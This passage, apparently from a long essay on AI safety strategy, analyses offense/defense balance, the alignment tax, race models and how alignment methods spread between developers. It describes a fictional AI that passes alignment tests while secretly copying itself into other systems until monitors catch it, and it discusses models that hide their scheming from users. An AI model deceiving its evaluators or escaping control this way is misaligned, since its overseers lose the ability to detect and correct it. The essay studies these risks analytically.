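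Suppose an attacker tries three fields, two defended by three such layers and one by a single layer. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.992² × 0.8, or 21%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the field with one layer. Protection against attack is therefore partly a weakest-link good, and the leader gains most by working on the weakest field.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that attackers have two advantages in cyber security. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all, and attacking is quicker than getting everyone to install a repair. But PauseAI also says that the large majority of people using AI to find flaws are on the defenders' side. A lead is especially useful here, because the leader's AI can look for flaws in common software before the followers' AI is able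 to find them, and developers can copy a repair very easily. The defenders' main problem is therefore old or neglected machines that nobody updates.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* illustrates a successful defence with a fictional logistics AI that passes its alignment tests but secretly wants more control over its network. It hides copies of itself in other systems. Another organisation's security software detects unusual traffic, a separate monitor detects unusual use of computing power, and people isolate the AI before it can do more. The defence depends on the AI moving slowly enough for people to meet and decide, and on its owners agreeing to shut it down.

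Biology looks much worse. The same post rates it as strongly favouring attack, though it calls its ratings speculative. The defences it lists include watching for new pathogens, designing vaccines faster, building factories in many places and screening orders for synthetic DNA. AI can shorten the design work, but people still have to build the factories and give the vaccines, and a six-month lead leaves little time for either. Screening needs no advanced AI, so governments could start before anyone has a dangerous system. But its protection depends on every supplier taking part, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

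Persuasion is harder to judge. PauseAI thinks attackers are winning on text, and notes that OpenAI withdrew its detector for AI-written text because it was too inaccurate. It is more hopeful about watermarks and digital signatures. These can show where a message came from, which helps against fakes, but they don't protect someone who knows an AI is talking and finds it convincing anyway. An aligned AI could point out manipulation, but this would help only if the person trusted it more than the manipulator. Persuasion could also weaken the other defences by influencing the people who run them.

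### Whether aligned AI can copy an attacker's strategy

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a more general reason for thinking that aligned AIs could compete with unaligned ones. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that aligned AIs can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in two-player games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow the same strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

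Suppose people with aligned systems control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, and each could copy its strategy. On average, they would still end up with 99% of the resources. They might do better by cooperating to shut the unaligned AI down. If this is right, the leader needs aligned systems that hold most of the resources and plan as well as their rivals, rather than a special plan for each danger.

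The alignment tax can break the assumption, because people can't copy the strategy of an unaligned AI that thinks better than their own. Even if both AIs think equally well, the unaligned AI can commit everything to a particular goal, while people mostly want *flexible influence*, which is power they can later use for whatever they decide they want. Christiano assumes that a good plan for a particular long-term goal can be turned into a good plan for gaining flexible influence. Critics reply that an AI which follows its user's present wishes has no long-term goal to plan for, so it can't simply search for a strategy in the same way. It might also lose out by stopping to ask what the user wants.

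People who want to survive can't copy some strategies. An AI that doesn't need breathable air or living customers can threaten to destroy them, but its opponents gain nothing by making the same threat. The argument about shares of resources also barely applies to a system that has 1% of them and wants to cause mass death, since it doesn't have to win anything.

Scruples can also be a disadvantage, because the worst owners of AI may be the first to expand industry and weapons as fast as possible, while better ones hesitate to change the world so drastically. Suppose an unaligned AI doubles its resources every three months, while aligned systems double theirs every four because they obey laws and consult people. If the aligned systems start with 99% of the resources, the unaligned AI catches up in about six and a half years. If they start with 80%, it catches up in two. The aligned systems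 would have that long to stop it, and stopping it early would take far fewer resources than stopping it later.

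## The cost of alignment and the incentive to adopt it

AI that obeys laws and consults people may gain resources more slowly than AI that does neither. This handicap is part of the alignment tax, which developers face long before their systems compete for control of anything. Followers who find the leader's method too expensive won't use it unless someone makes them, and a leader under pressure may not use it either.

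### What a developer pays

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits Paul Christiano with the idea of the alignment tax, which it calls a "safety tax". In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano compares the cost of a safe system with the cost of the most efficient system that can do the same task. He thinks society has a good chance of coping with a 10% gap, but probably not with a tenfold one. A tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply its owners' share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, so even a few people using unsafe AI would soon matter a great deal.

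Christiano makes an exception for a safety-conscious project with a large lead, which could get by with inefficient AI until it found something better. A method with a high alignment tax may therefore be good enough only for the leader.

Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the capability a model loses by being aligned. The development tax is what the company spends on researchers, computing power and human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model aligned enough to release.

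Lost capability can also appear as a running cost. Suppose an aligned model matches an unaligned one only if it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one. It then costs twice as much to run, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it writes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers on average, a tax of 30%. (Leike gave 40%, and a reader of Leike's post corrected him.)

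Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would be a smaller share of a larger model's budget. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later took about three. Even three months is longer than the median time a top model has led Epoch AI's index, which is about seven weeks. Leike also warns that more capable models will need new methods, so a company can't keep the delay short just by speeding up its current process.

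The alignment tax matters less for AI that the leader uses only for alignment research, because that AI has no customers to lose. If the research needed computing power worth 1% of the next model's development cost, a performance tax of 1,000% would raise that share to only 11%. A delay would still hurt because it would shorten the leader's lead. But the leader could align the AI's successors with a method far too expensive for a product.

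### When a developer will pay

A company that weighs costs and benefits adopts an alignment method if

gain from lower risk + gain from better products + penalties avoided > alignment tax.

Only the company's own gains count on the left. Suppose the company is one of the five developers in the earlier example, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that the method cuts to 1%. It is worth $500 billion and would lose everything in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The method costs it $40 billion in sales and delay, brings in $5 billion from customers who like the better-behaved model, and avoids no penalties. (All these amounts are invented.)

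If no other developer uses the method, adopting it lowers total risk by 5.9 percentage points, which is worth about $30 billion to the company. The extra sales bring its gain to $35 billion, but adopting would still leave it $5 billion worse off, so it doesn't adopt. If a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world $50 trillion, the same reduction in risk is worth about $3 trillion to everyone else.

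The company would adopt the method if it faced a $10 billion fine for not using it, or if the method cost only $30 billion. It would also adopt the method if other developers became sufficiently unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because preventing a catastrophe of its own would then be worth more to the company.

| Other developers using the method | Company's total gain | Adopts at a cost of $40 billion? |
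|---|---|---|
| None | $35 billion | No |
| One | $37 billion | No |
| Two | $41 billion | Yes |
| Three | $44 billion | Yes |
| Four | $48 billion | Yes |

In this example, if two developers started, the others would follow. Real companies may be harder to persuade. If a developer in the example believed its system was only a tenth as dangerous, it would gain only about a tenth as much from lowering the risk.

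*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons why a company may gain less from making its AI safe than the world does. Customers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is, so they won't pay much extra for safety. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Courts can make a company pay for damage only until its money runs out, which limits how much it can lose in a catastrophe. Like AI companies, drug companies want to reach the market quickly, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

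Companies may also not weigh costs and benefits this neatly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines the common assumption that a developer will give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety and choose the measures that add the most safety within that limit. It points out that developers don't necessarily choose measures this way. A company might then skip a method that sacrifices little usefulness and adopt one that sacrifices more.

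### A race between two teams

Competition discourages caution because a careful developer may come second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

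A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one of two teams is 0.2 ahead in capability, both know it, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would give the follower only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it chooses the lower safety level. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, for a payoff of less than 0.2. Losing would give it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it lets the leader win. The leader therefore chooses 0.4 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

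If the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower stops competing when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level and *e* is enmity. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity at 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same gap and enmity at 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe. The follower never builds anything in these cases, but its presence determines how careful the leader is.

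More teams usually make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does more information. When enmity is at its maximum and *μ* is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

A leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to take fewer precautions, and so does a team that knows it is weak. But knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *μ* of 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everybody's. Extra teams can reduce the risk too, when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

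A later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues largely reverses the finding about information. Jensen and colleagues report that, in this model, publishing capabilities lowers risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The effect of public rankings on safety therefore depends on how intense the rivalry is.

People seem to take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous choice, so unsafe choices on one side could spread to the other. Behaviour in a game is only weak evidence about companies.

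All this depends on the winner getting a large prize. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants often do better, because they can copy the first company's research and learn from its mistakes. If so, delaying a few months for an alignment method hurts a developer much less than the race model suggests.

Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring the risk to others. In his model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. The desire to win accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between the two cases if racing at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it has a 25% chance. These shares are averages because the result depends on which motive Gan removes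 first. He sets the strength of the desire to win to make the laboratories race at the speed he assumes, so the model can't show that real laboratories care this much about winning.

### Whether only the winner's safety counts

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out disasters caused by the losing team. They explain in a footnote that only the winner's safety matters, and that a team counts as the winner if its careless AI causes a disaster first. If this leader-only assumption is right, only one team needs to use an alignment method, although nobody may know in advance which one.

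Jensen and colleagues analyse the race they model in two cases, one where only the winner's system can cause a disaster and one where either system can. Suppose one developer's system has a 99% chance of being safe, its rival's has a 60% chance, and the careful developer has an 80% chance of winning. In the first case, the chance of safety is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6, which leaves a risk of 9%. In the second, if the two risks are independent, the chance of safety is 0.99 × 0.6, which leaves a risk of 41%. Improving the careful developer's odds of winning reduces the risk a lot in the first case, but doesn't change it in the second unless the rival behaves differently as a result.

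Under either assumption, Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy for one developer's computing power can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can be careful without losing the race. A small subsidy, however, can increase the risk, because it may only make the race closer.

*To regulate or not* (2019) uses a third assumption, in which a developer that skips safety may suffer a setback but doesn't harm anyone else. Careful developers would then have no safety reason to care what others do. The assumption may fit failures that ruin a company, but not the catastrophes that make people worry about an AI race.

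### When holding back is the better choice

People often describe an AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks it may be more like a *stag hunt*. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter wants to hunt the stag if the others do, but would rather catch a hare than wait for the stag alone.

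In his example of two countries, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Whether this is a stag hunt depends on how the country values the futures in which people survive. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to a future it leads, 0.5 to one its rival leads, 0.75 to a shared one, and 0 to extinction. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the country's expected payoffs.

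| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each side does best by matching the other, so holding back together and rushing together are both stable.

Even with the same risks, this can become a prisoner's dilemma if the country values the outcomes differently. Suppose it places no value on a future under its rival and values a shared future at only 0.5. Holding back together is then worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 from rushing alone, so the country rushes whatever its rival does. Enmity is harmful here for the same reason as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

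Carlsmith also considers a case in which both sides should hold back whatever the other does, which could happen if each country's rush added its own risk of extinction. With independent failures and the values in the table, the chance of surviving two rushed projects is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so rushing against a rushing rival is worth 0.15, while holding back is worth 0.20. Assuming that only the winner's safety counts therefore makes racing look more attractive, because it leaves out the danger that a second racer adds.

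Believing in the danger matters even more. If the rival thinks there is no risk of extinction, it does better by rushing whatever the other country does. Its payoff from rushing alone is 1, compared with 0.75 if both hold back. It gains nothing from an agreement to slow down, since it values a shared future no more than an even chance of winning the race. The country that believes in the danger can see this, and its best reply is to rush as well. Evidence of misalignment that convinces the sceptic could therefore do more good than a promise to slow down from the country that already believes.

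*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that advocates of racing overestimate the prize and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race.

### Conditions for cooperation

A country in a stag hunt needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. Askell and colleagues give a general rule for two AI companies. If *p* is the chance that the other company cooperates, a company should cooperate when

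*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Here *a* is the country's payoff if it and its rival both cooperate, *b* if only the country does, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. With the payoffs from the stag-hunt table, the country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to hold back too.

Under the formula, five conditions favour cooperation: trust that the other side will cooperate (high *p*), a large benefit from cooperating together (high *a*), a small loss from being the only one to cooperate (high *b*), a small gain from exploiting the other's cooperation (low *c*), and a large loss if nobody cooperates (low *d*). If a penalty cut the payoff for rushing alone from 0.5 to 0.4, the required trust would fall to 35%. If the rival faced the same penalty, it would need less trust too, and each side's greater willingness to cooperate would give the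 other more reason to trust it.

Distrust can also reinforce itself, and a close race makes cooperation harder because a small betrayal may be enough to win. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that treating companies as either cooperating or defecting is a simplification. A company may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. But companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust early and punish betrayal later, which one-off games leave out.

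### How cheaper safety can lead to more risk

Lowering the alignment tax makes adoption more likely, but adoption may reduce risk less than expected. Drivers who feel safer in a seat belt may drive faster, an effect known as *risk compensation*. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe of the trade-off between safety and performance. In one scenario, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

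Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk to build a system with a capability of 100 points. A new alignment method cuts the risk of that system to 4%. The company could keep the extra safety, but it could also use the method to build a 130-point system at the original 10% risk. If its rivals are likely to do the same, it may feel forced to build the more capable system. If every developer adopts the method and responds this way, total risk does not change.

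Companies that are already building the most capable systems they can have no way to turn extra safety into extra performance, so all of it lowers the risk. In the model, alignment research therefore helps most reliably when companies are reckless. Small improvements may do little to lower the risk from cautious companies, which have been limiting performance for safety's sake and can now increase it. An improvement can even increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks the assumptions this requires are too restrictive to be likely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself makes more capable systems possible.

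The alignment tax may also change which developer leads. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (p doom is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that without regulation, cautious companies will adopt new safety methods and slow down while reckless ones won't. Since more capable companies also improve faster, a reckless company that gets ahead will extend its lead. This argument applies only to methods that slow a developer down, and its conclusion would reverse for a method that made systems both safer and more useful.

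A developer may become less safe as it grows, even if it keeps the same balance between safety and performance. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise with spending on safety and fall as the system's performance rises. The steeper the fall, the larger the tax. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1, and safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If the developer quadruples its spending on each, both double. If the tax is high, so that doubling performance divides the odds by 2.8, the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90% to 86%. If the tax is low, so that doubling performance divides the odds by only 1.4, the chance rises to 93%. Cheaper computing power would therefore reduce safety if the tax were high and improve it if the tax were low.

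### Whether alignment can pay for itself

The alignment tax can be negative. Leike reports that people comparing answers preferred a small InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The small model had been trained with human feedback to be helpful, while GPT-3 often just continued the user's text. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to adopt that method even if they didn't care about safety. Similarly, Jensen and colleagues say that people are unlikely to buy self-driving cars unless they are both safe and capable.

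But the same training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some tests of translation and question answering, and OpenAI recovered most but not all of the loss by mixing the original training data back in. Leike also notes that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors, and that more people then used the competitors. The competitors differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the safeguards drove customers away. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch models.

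Experiments from 2026 suggest that some corrections take very little computation to apply. The methods that Chen and colleagues' Claude agents found took only about half an hour of training on one chip, without significantly harming the small model's other abilities. Finding them took far more work, but one developer can do that for everyone. The result doesn't show how much it would take to align a much more capable system.

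Customers reward only the alignment they can see. They notice when a model ignores their instructions or flatters them, and they can switch to a competitor. But a scheming model would behave well in ordinary use, so a company that had paid to remove the scheming would have no visible advantage over a rival that hadn't.

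## How a leader's methods reach other developers

A follower may want the leader's alignment method and be able to afford it, but not know how to use it. It may also lack the data, skilled staff or computing power that the method needs. Methods pass between AI companies through research papers, employees changing jobs and other routes, each of which supplies only some of what a follower needs. The transfer also has to be fast, because a leader following Plan C is only two to nine months ahead.

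### The spread of training from human feedback

The best-documented case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the usual version, people first write examples of good answers, and the developer trains a model to imitate them. People then compare several of the model's answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

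Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an earlier version, without the written examples, to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. The team came from both OpenAI and DeepMind. Contractors watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two and chose the better one. If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that people will choose the first with probability

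e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a scoring rule by hand.

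Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, traces how developers then applied the method to language models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues publish their work on games and robots |
| 2019 | OpenAI applies the method to language models |
| 2020 | OpenAI uses it to improve summaries |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT recipe |
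| 2022 | Anthropic and DeepMind use it for chat assistants |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT and credits RLHF |
| July 2023 | Meta uses it for Llama 2 |
| Late 2023 | Any developer that wants a good model needs some form of training on preferences |

Meta adopted RLHF six years after the first paper on it and 16 months after OpenAI published a way to train chatbots with it. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) lists RLHF as a notable difference between Llama 2 and the first LLaMA, which Meta had released five months earlier.

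RLHF spread because it made products better and took few extra resources. Leike reported that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the full-sized version's answers in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The last stage of training used 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3 had. Leike's higher estimate was for the whole project, including researchers and human feedback. The low resource requirements mattered because, as Ouyang and colleagues warned, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

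Even so, many companies doubted that they needed RLHF. Lambert recalls a popular slogan of 2023 that imitating written examples was enough for alignment. At Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) write in *Llama 2* that many of them had also preferred written examples and found reinforcement learning "a somewhat shadowy field", but changed their minds when it proved effective and saved time and money. A model that imitates people's writing also imitates their worst answers, and can't do better than the best writer among them. But people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either.

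Even developers willing to adopt a leader's methods could struggle to collect the human feedback they required. Meta trained Llama 2's chat version on more than a million human annotations, according to *IterAlign* (2024). Lambert puts the necessary data budgets at $100,000 to $1 million, too much for many groups that release their models openly. People also disagree about which answers are good. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (October 2023) still listed disagreement among the difficulties of collecting feedback.

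RLHF trains a model towards whatever its developer rewards, so developers can share the technique without sharing an aim. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to match the preferences of its contractors, who followed instructions from its researchers. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, because it was better at following instructions. Another developer could use the same technique to train a model to flatter customers. The fact that nearly every developer uses RLHF is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that all their models are aligned.

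### Papers, tools, specifications and people

A published paper can explain a method completely and still omit something that other developers need to make it work. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), published in May 2023, trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It is simpler than RLHF, but Lambert knows of no clearly influential model that used it until the autumn. A learning rate that was too high had held the method back for about five months, because it changed the model too much at each step. The first successes, including two models Lambert worked on, all depended on lowering it.

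Released code and data can save a follower much of this work, because it can use them unchanged. But someone has to keep producing good data. Lambert notes that a year after those first successes, open developers' best preference dataset was still the one they had started with. Open and closed developers also learn from each other, and companies with closed models often adopt techniques from open-weight ones, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

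Testing tools can spread in the same way. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and looks for bad behaviour. Anthropic had described such audits in its report on Claude 4 more than four months earlier. A follower that runs Petri can find out that its model deceives users, but still has to work out how to stop the deception.

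A *model specification* describes how a developer wants its model to behave, for example when a user's request conflicts with the law. Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude in May 2023, and OpenAI published its first Model Spec a year later, though OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic's example. OpenAI has put its specification in the public domain, so other developers can copy it freely. Developers that copy it still need a technique for getting a model to follow it reliably.

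Experienced staff can supply much of what papers leave out, such as which settings to use and which results to distrust. RLHF spread partly through people changing jobs. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and on InstructGPT at OpenAI. Two of the 2017 paper's OpenAI authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, helped found Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic published extensive research on RLHF the following year. Employees can't legally take their old employer's data or model weights with them, and their new employer may not give them the computing power or authority to use what they know. These employees also know how to build more capable models, so a company that hires them for safety work may catch up in capabilities faster.

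### Joint testing and customer demand

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August, about two months after they began. Anthropic found, for instance, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users do harm. Such an exchange can reveal faults that a company's own tests miss, but it doesn't provide the data or training needed to correct them. It also requires two rivals to accept the risk of embarrassing results.

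Customers can get a fault corrected much faster. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that many complained. OpenAI's chief executive promised fixes, and the company withdrew the update within days. But customer pressure only gives a developer a reason to find a method, and it may fade before the problem is solved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, tested ChatGPT in early May and found that its behaviour was still strange.

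Customers can't complain about scheming they never see, so pressure to remove it would have to come from regulators, researchers or the company's own staff.

### Safety policies and the "race to the top"

Anthropic hopes that its own good conduct will lead its rivals to improve theirs, which it calls a "race to the top". On this view, rivals can dismiss a careful company only if it falls behind. If it competes successfully, regulators can ask why others don't take the same precautions, researchers may prefer to work for it, and some customers may prefer to buy from it. A company that finds ways to be both safe and competitive therefore gives its rivals a reason to copy its methods. One of Anthropic's co-founders has called this central to the company's mission.

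In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025), Adler accepts that competition can improve safety, for example when customers complain about an unreliable model. But he argues that this pressure does not ensure that every developer acts safely. His main example is Anthropic's safety framework, a document that explains how a company will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and Meta published its own 17 months later. Adler also wants minimum standards for everyone, and notes that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed a race to the top would be enough.

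Even those 17 months may overstate how quickly competition led Meta to adopt a safety framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta published its framework that month. Anthropic's example may have made it easier for governments to ask for the promise, but the deadline probably explains the timing better than competition does.

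Bengio and colleagues count at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. Copying a document needs no special data or chips, so this should be one of the easiest practices to spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

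Companies have copied the idea of a framework much more readily than its strongest commitments. The gap is widest in governance, such as having a senior officer responsible for risk, where the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. A lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain this gap, since other industries have had such officers for decades. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened over time, and several companies that judged their own risks relative to their competitors'. In that case imitation can lower standards, because each company can justify looser rules by pointing to another's. The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, though, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

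In the five-developer example, Adler's objection matters most when the developer that ignores the race to the top is much more dangerous than the others. Suppose the race cuts the risk from each of the other four from 10% to 5%, while the fifth stays at 10%. Total risk is then 27%, compared with 23% if a minimum standard had brought all five down to 5%, so the standard adds little. But if the fifth developer has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, total risk is 59%, and bringing that developer down to 5% reduces the total by more than the other four's improvements did.

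*Safety cases* have spread even less than strong frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long used them, and that leading AI developers now feature them prominently in their safety policies. Yet Bengio and colleagues describe adoption as limited and inconsistent. They cite a study of 20 organisations in which few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether documented safeguards worked in practice.

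Safety cases probably spread less easily than RLHF because they bring a developer no immediate reward. A safety case doesn't make a chatbot more pleasant to use, and a company can't tell from a quick experiment whether the case's argument is sound. Researchers still disagree about how to write one for AI, and Feakins wants to rethink existing approaches to arguing that a system is aligned. A company that writes an honest safety case may also find that it can't justify releasing its model, which becomes more likely as models become more dangerous.

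### Whether a model inherits alignment from another model's outputs

A follower can skip all these routes and use distillation, training its own model on the leader's answers. This is the fastest way to copy visible behaviour. Within about five weeks of the first LLaMA's release in February 2023, university researchers had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models to build two chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's makers used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, without using RLHF. Touvron and colleagues wrote that such models showed promise but fell short of the closed models they imitated.

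If the leader's model is aligned, a model trained on its answers might become aligned too, even if the follower only wanted to copy skills. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models that learned reasoning from a stronger model with ordinary instruction-tuned models.

| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers to harmless prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
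| Stereotyped answers to harmless prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Private data leaked after three examples of protecting it | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private data leaked after three examples of leaking it | 96.5% | 49.7% |

The distilled models were much better at protecting private data, slightly more toxic, and twice as likely to stereotype people. These are averages over groups of models, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the results. Still, the results suggest that a follower can acquire a model's abilities without acquiring all of its good behaviour.

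One reason is that a model can learn only from the situations its training data covers. If one in a thousand of the leader's conversations (a hypothetical figure) shows how its model handles a dangerous or morally difficult request, then 10,000 transcripts, the number in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack, would contain about ten such examples. A follower that collects mainly programming transcripts would get even fewer.

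Distillation may also pass on faults more readily than strengths. In general experiments on neural networks, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that the "student" model disproportionately picked up the mistakes of the "teacher" it was trained to copy. This effect grew stronger as the student relied more on the teacher.

Even a follower that tries to copy safe behaviour may get uneven results. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on teachers' written reasoning about safety and found a gap between students and teachers that did not simply shrink as the teacher became larger or more capable. A model with 14 billion parameters lost 48–57% of its general usefulness when it learned from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion.

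Other experiments suggest that traits can pass between models without appearing in the text. In the 2025 study that discovered this effect, called *subliminal learning*, researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes showed a fondness for cats too. If alignment could spread this way, a follower's model might acquire it from programming transcripts without the follower noticing.

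There are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Second, hidden traits seem to pass mainly between models with a common origin. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied whether a student model would confess to misalignment that its teacher was hiding. Distillation made confessions more likely, but most of this gain disappeared when the two models started from different base models. A rival company normally trains its own base model, so its models would probably not inherit the leader's hidden traits, good or bad.

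Prasanna and colleagues also found ways to pass on a teacher's capabilities while transferring much less of its preference for an animal, which stood in for misalignment. They want to extract useful skills from a model that may be misaligned. The same result is less welcome when the teacher is aligned, since it suggests that distillation can pass on a teacher's capabilities without its values.

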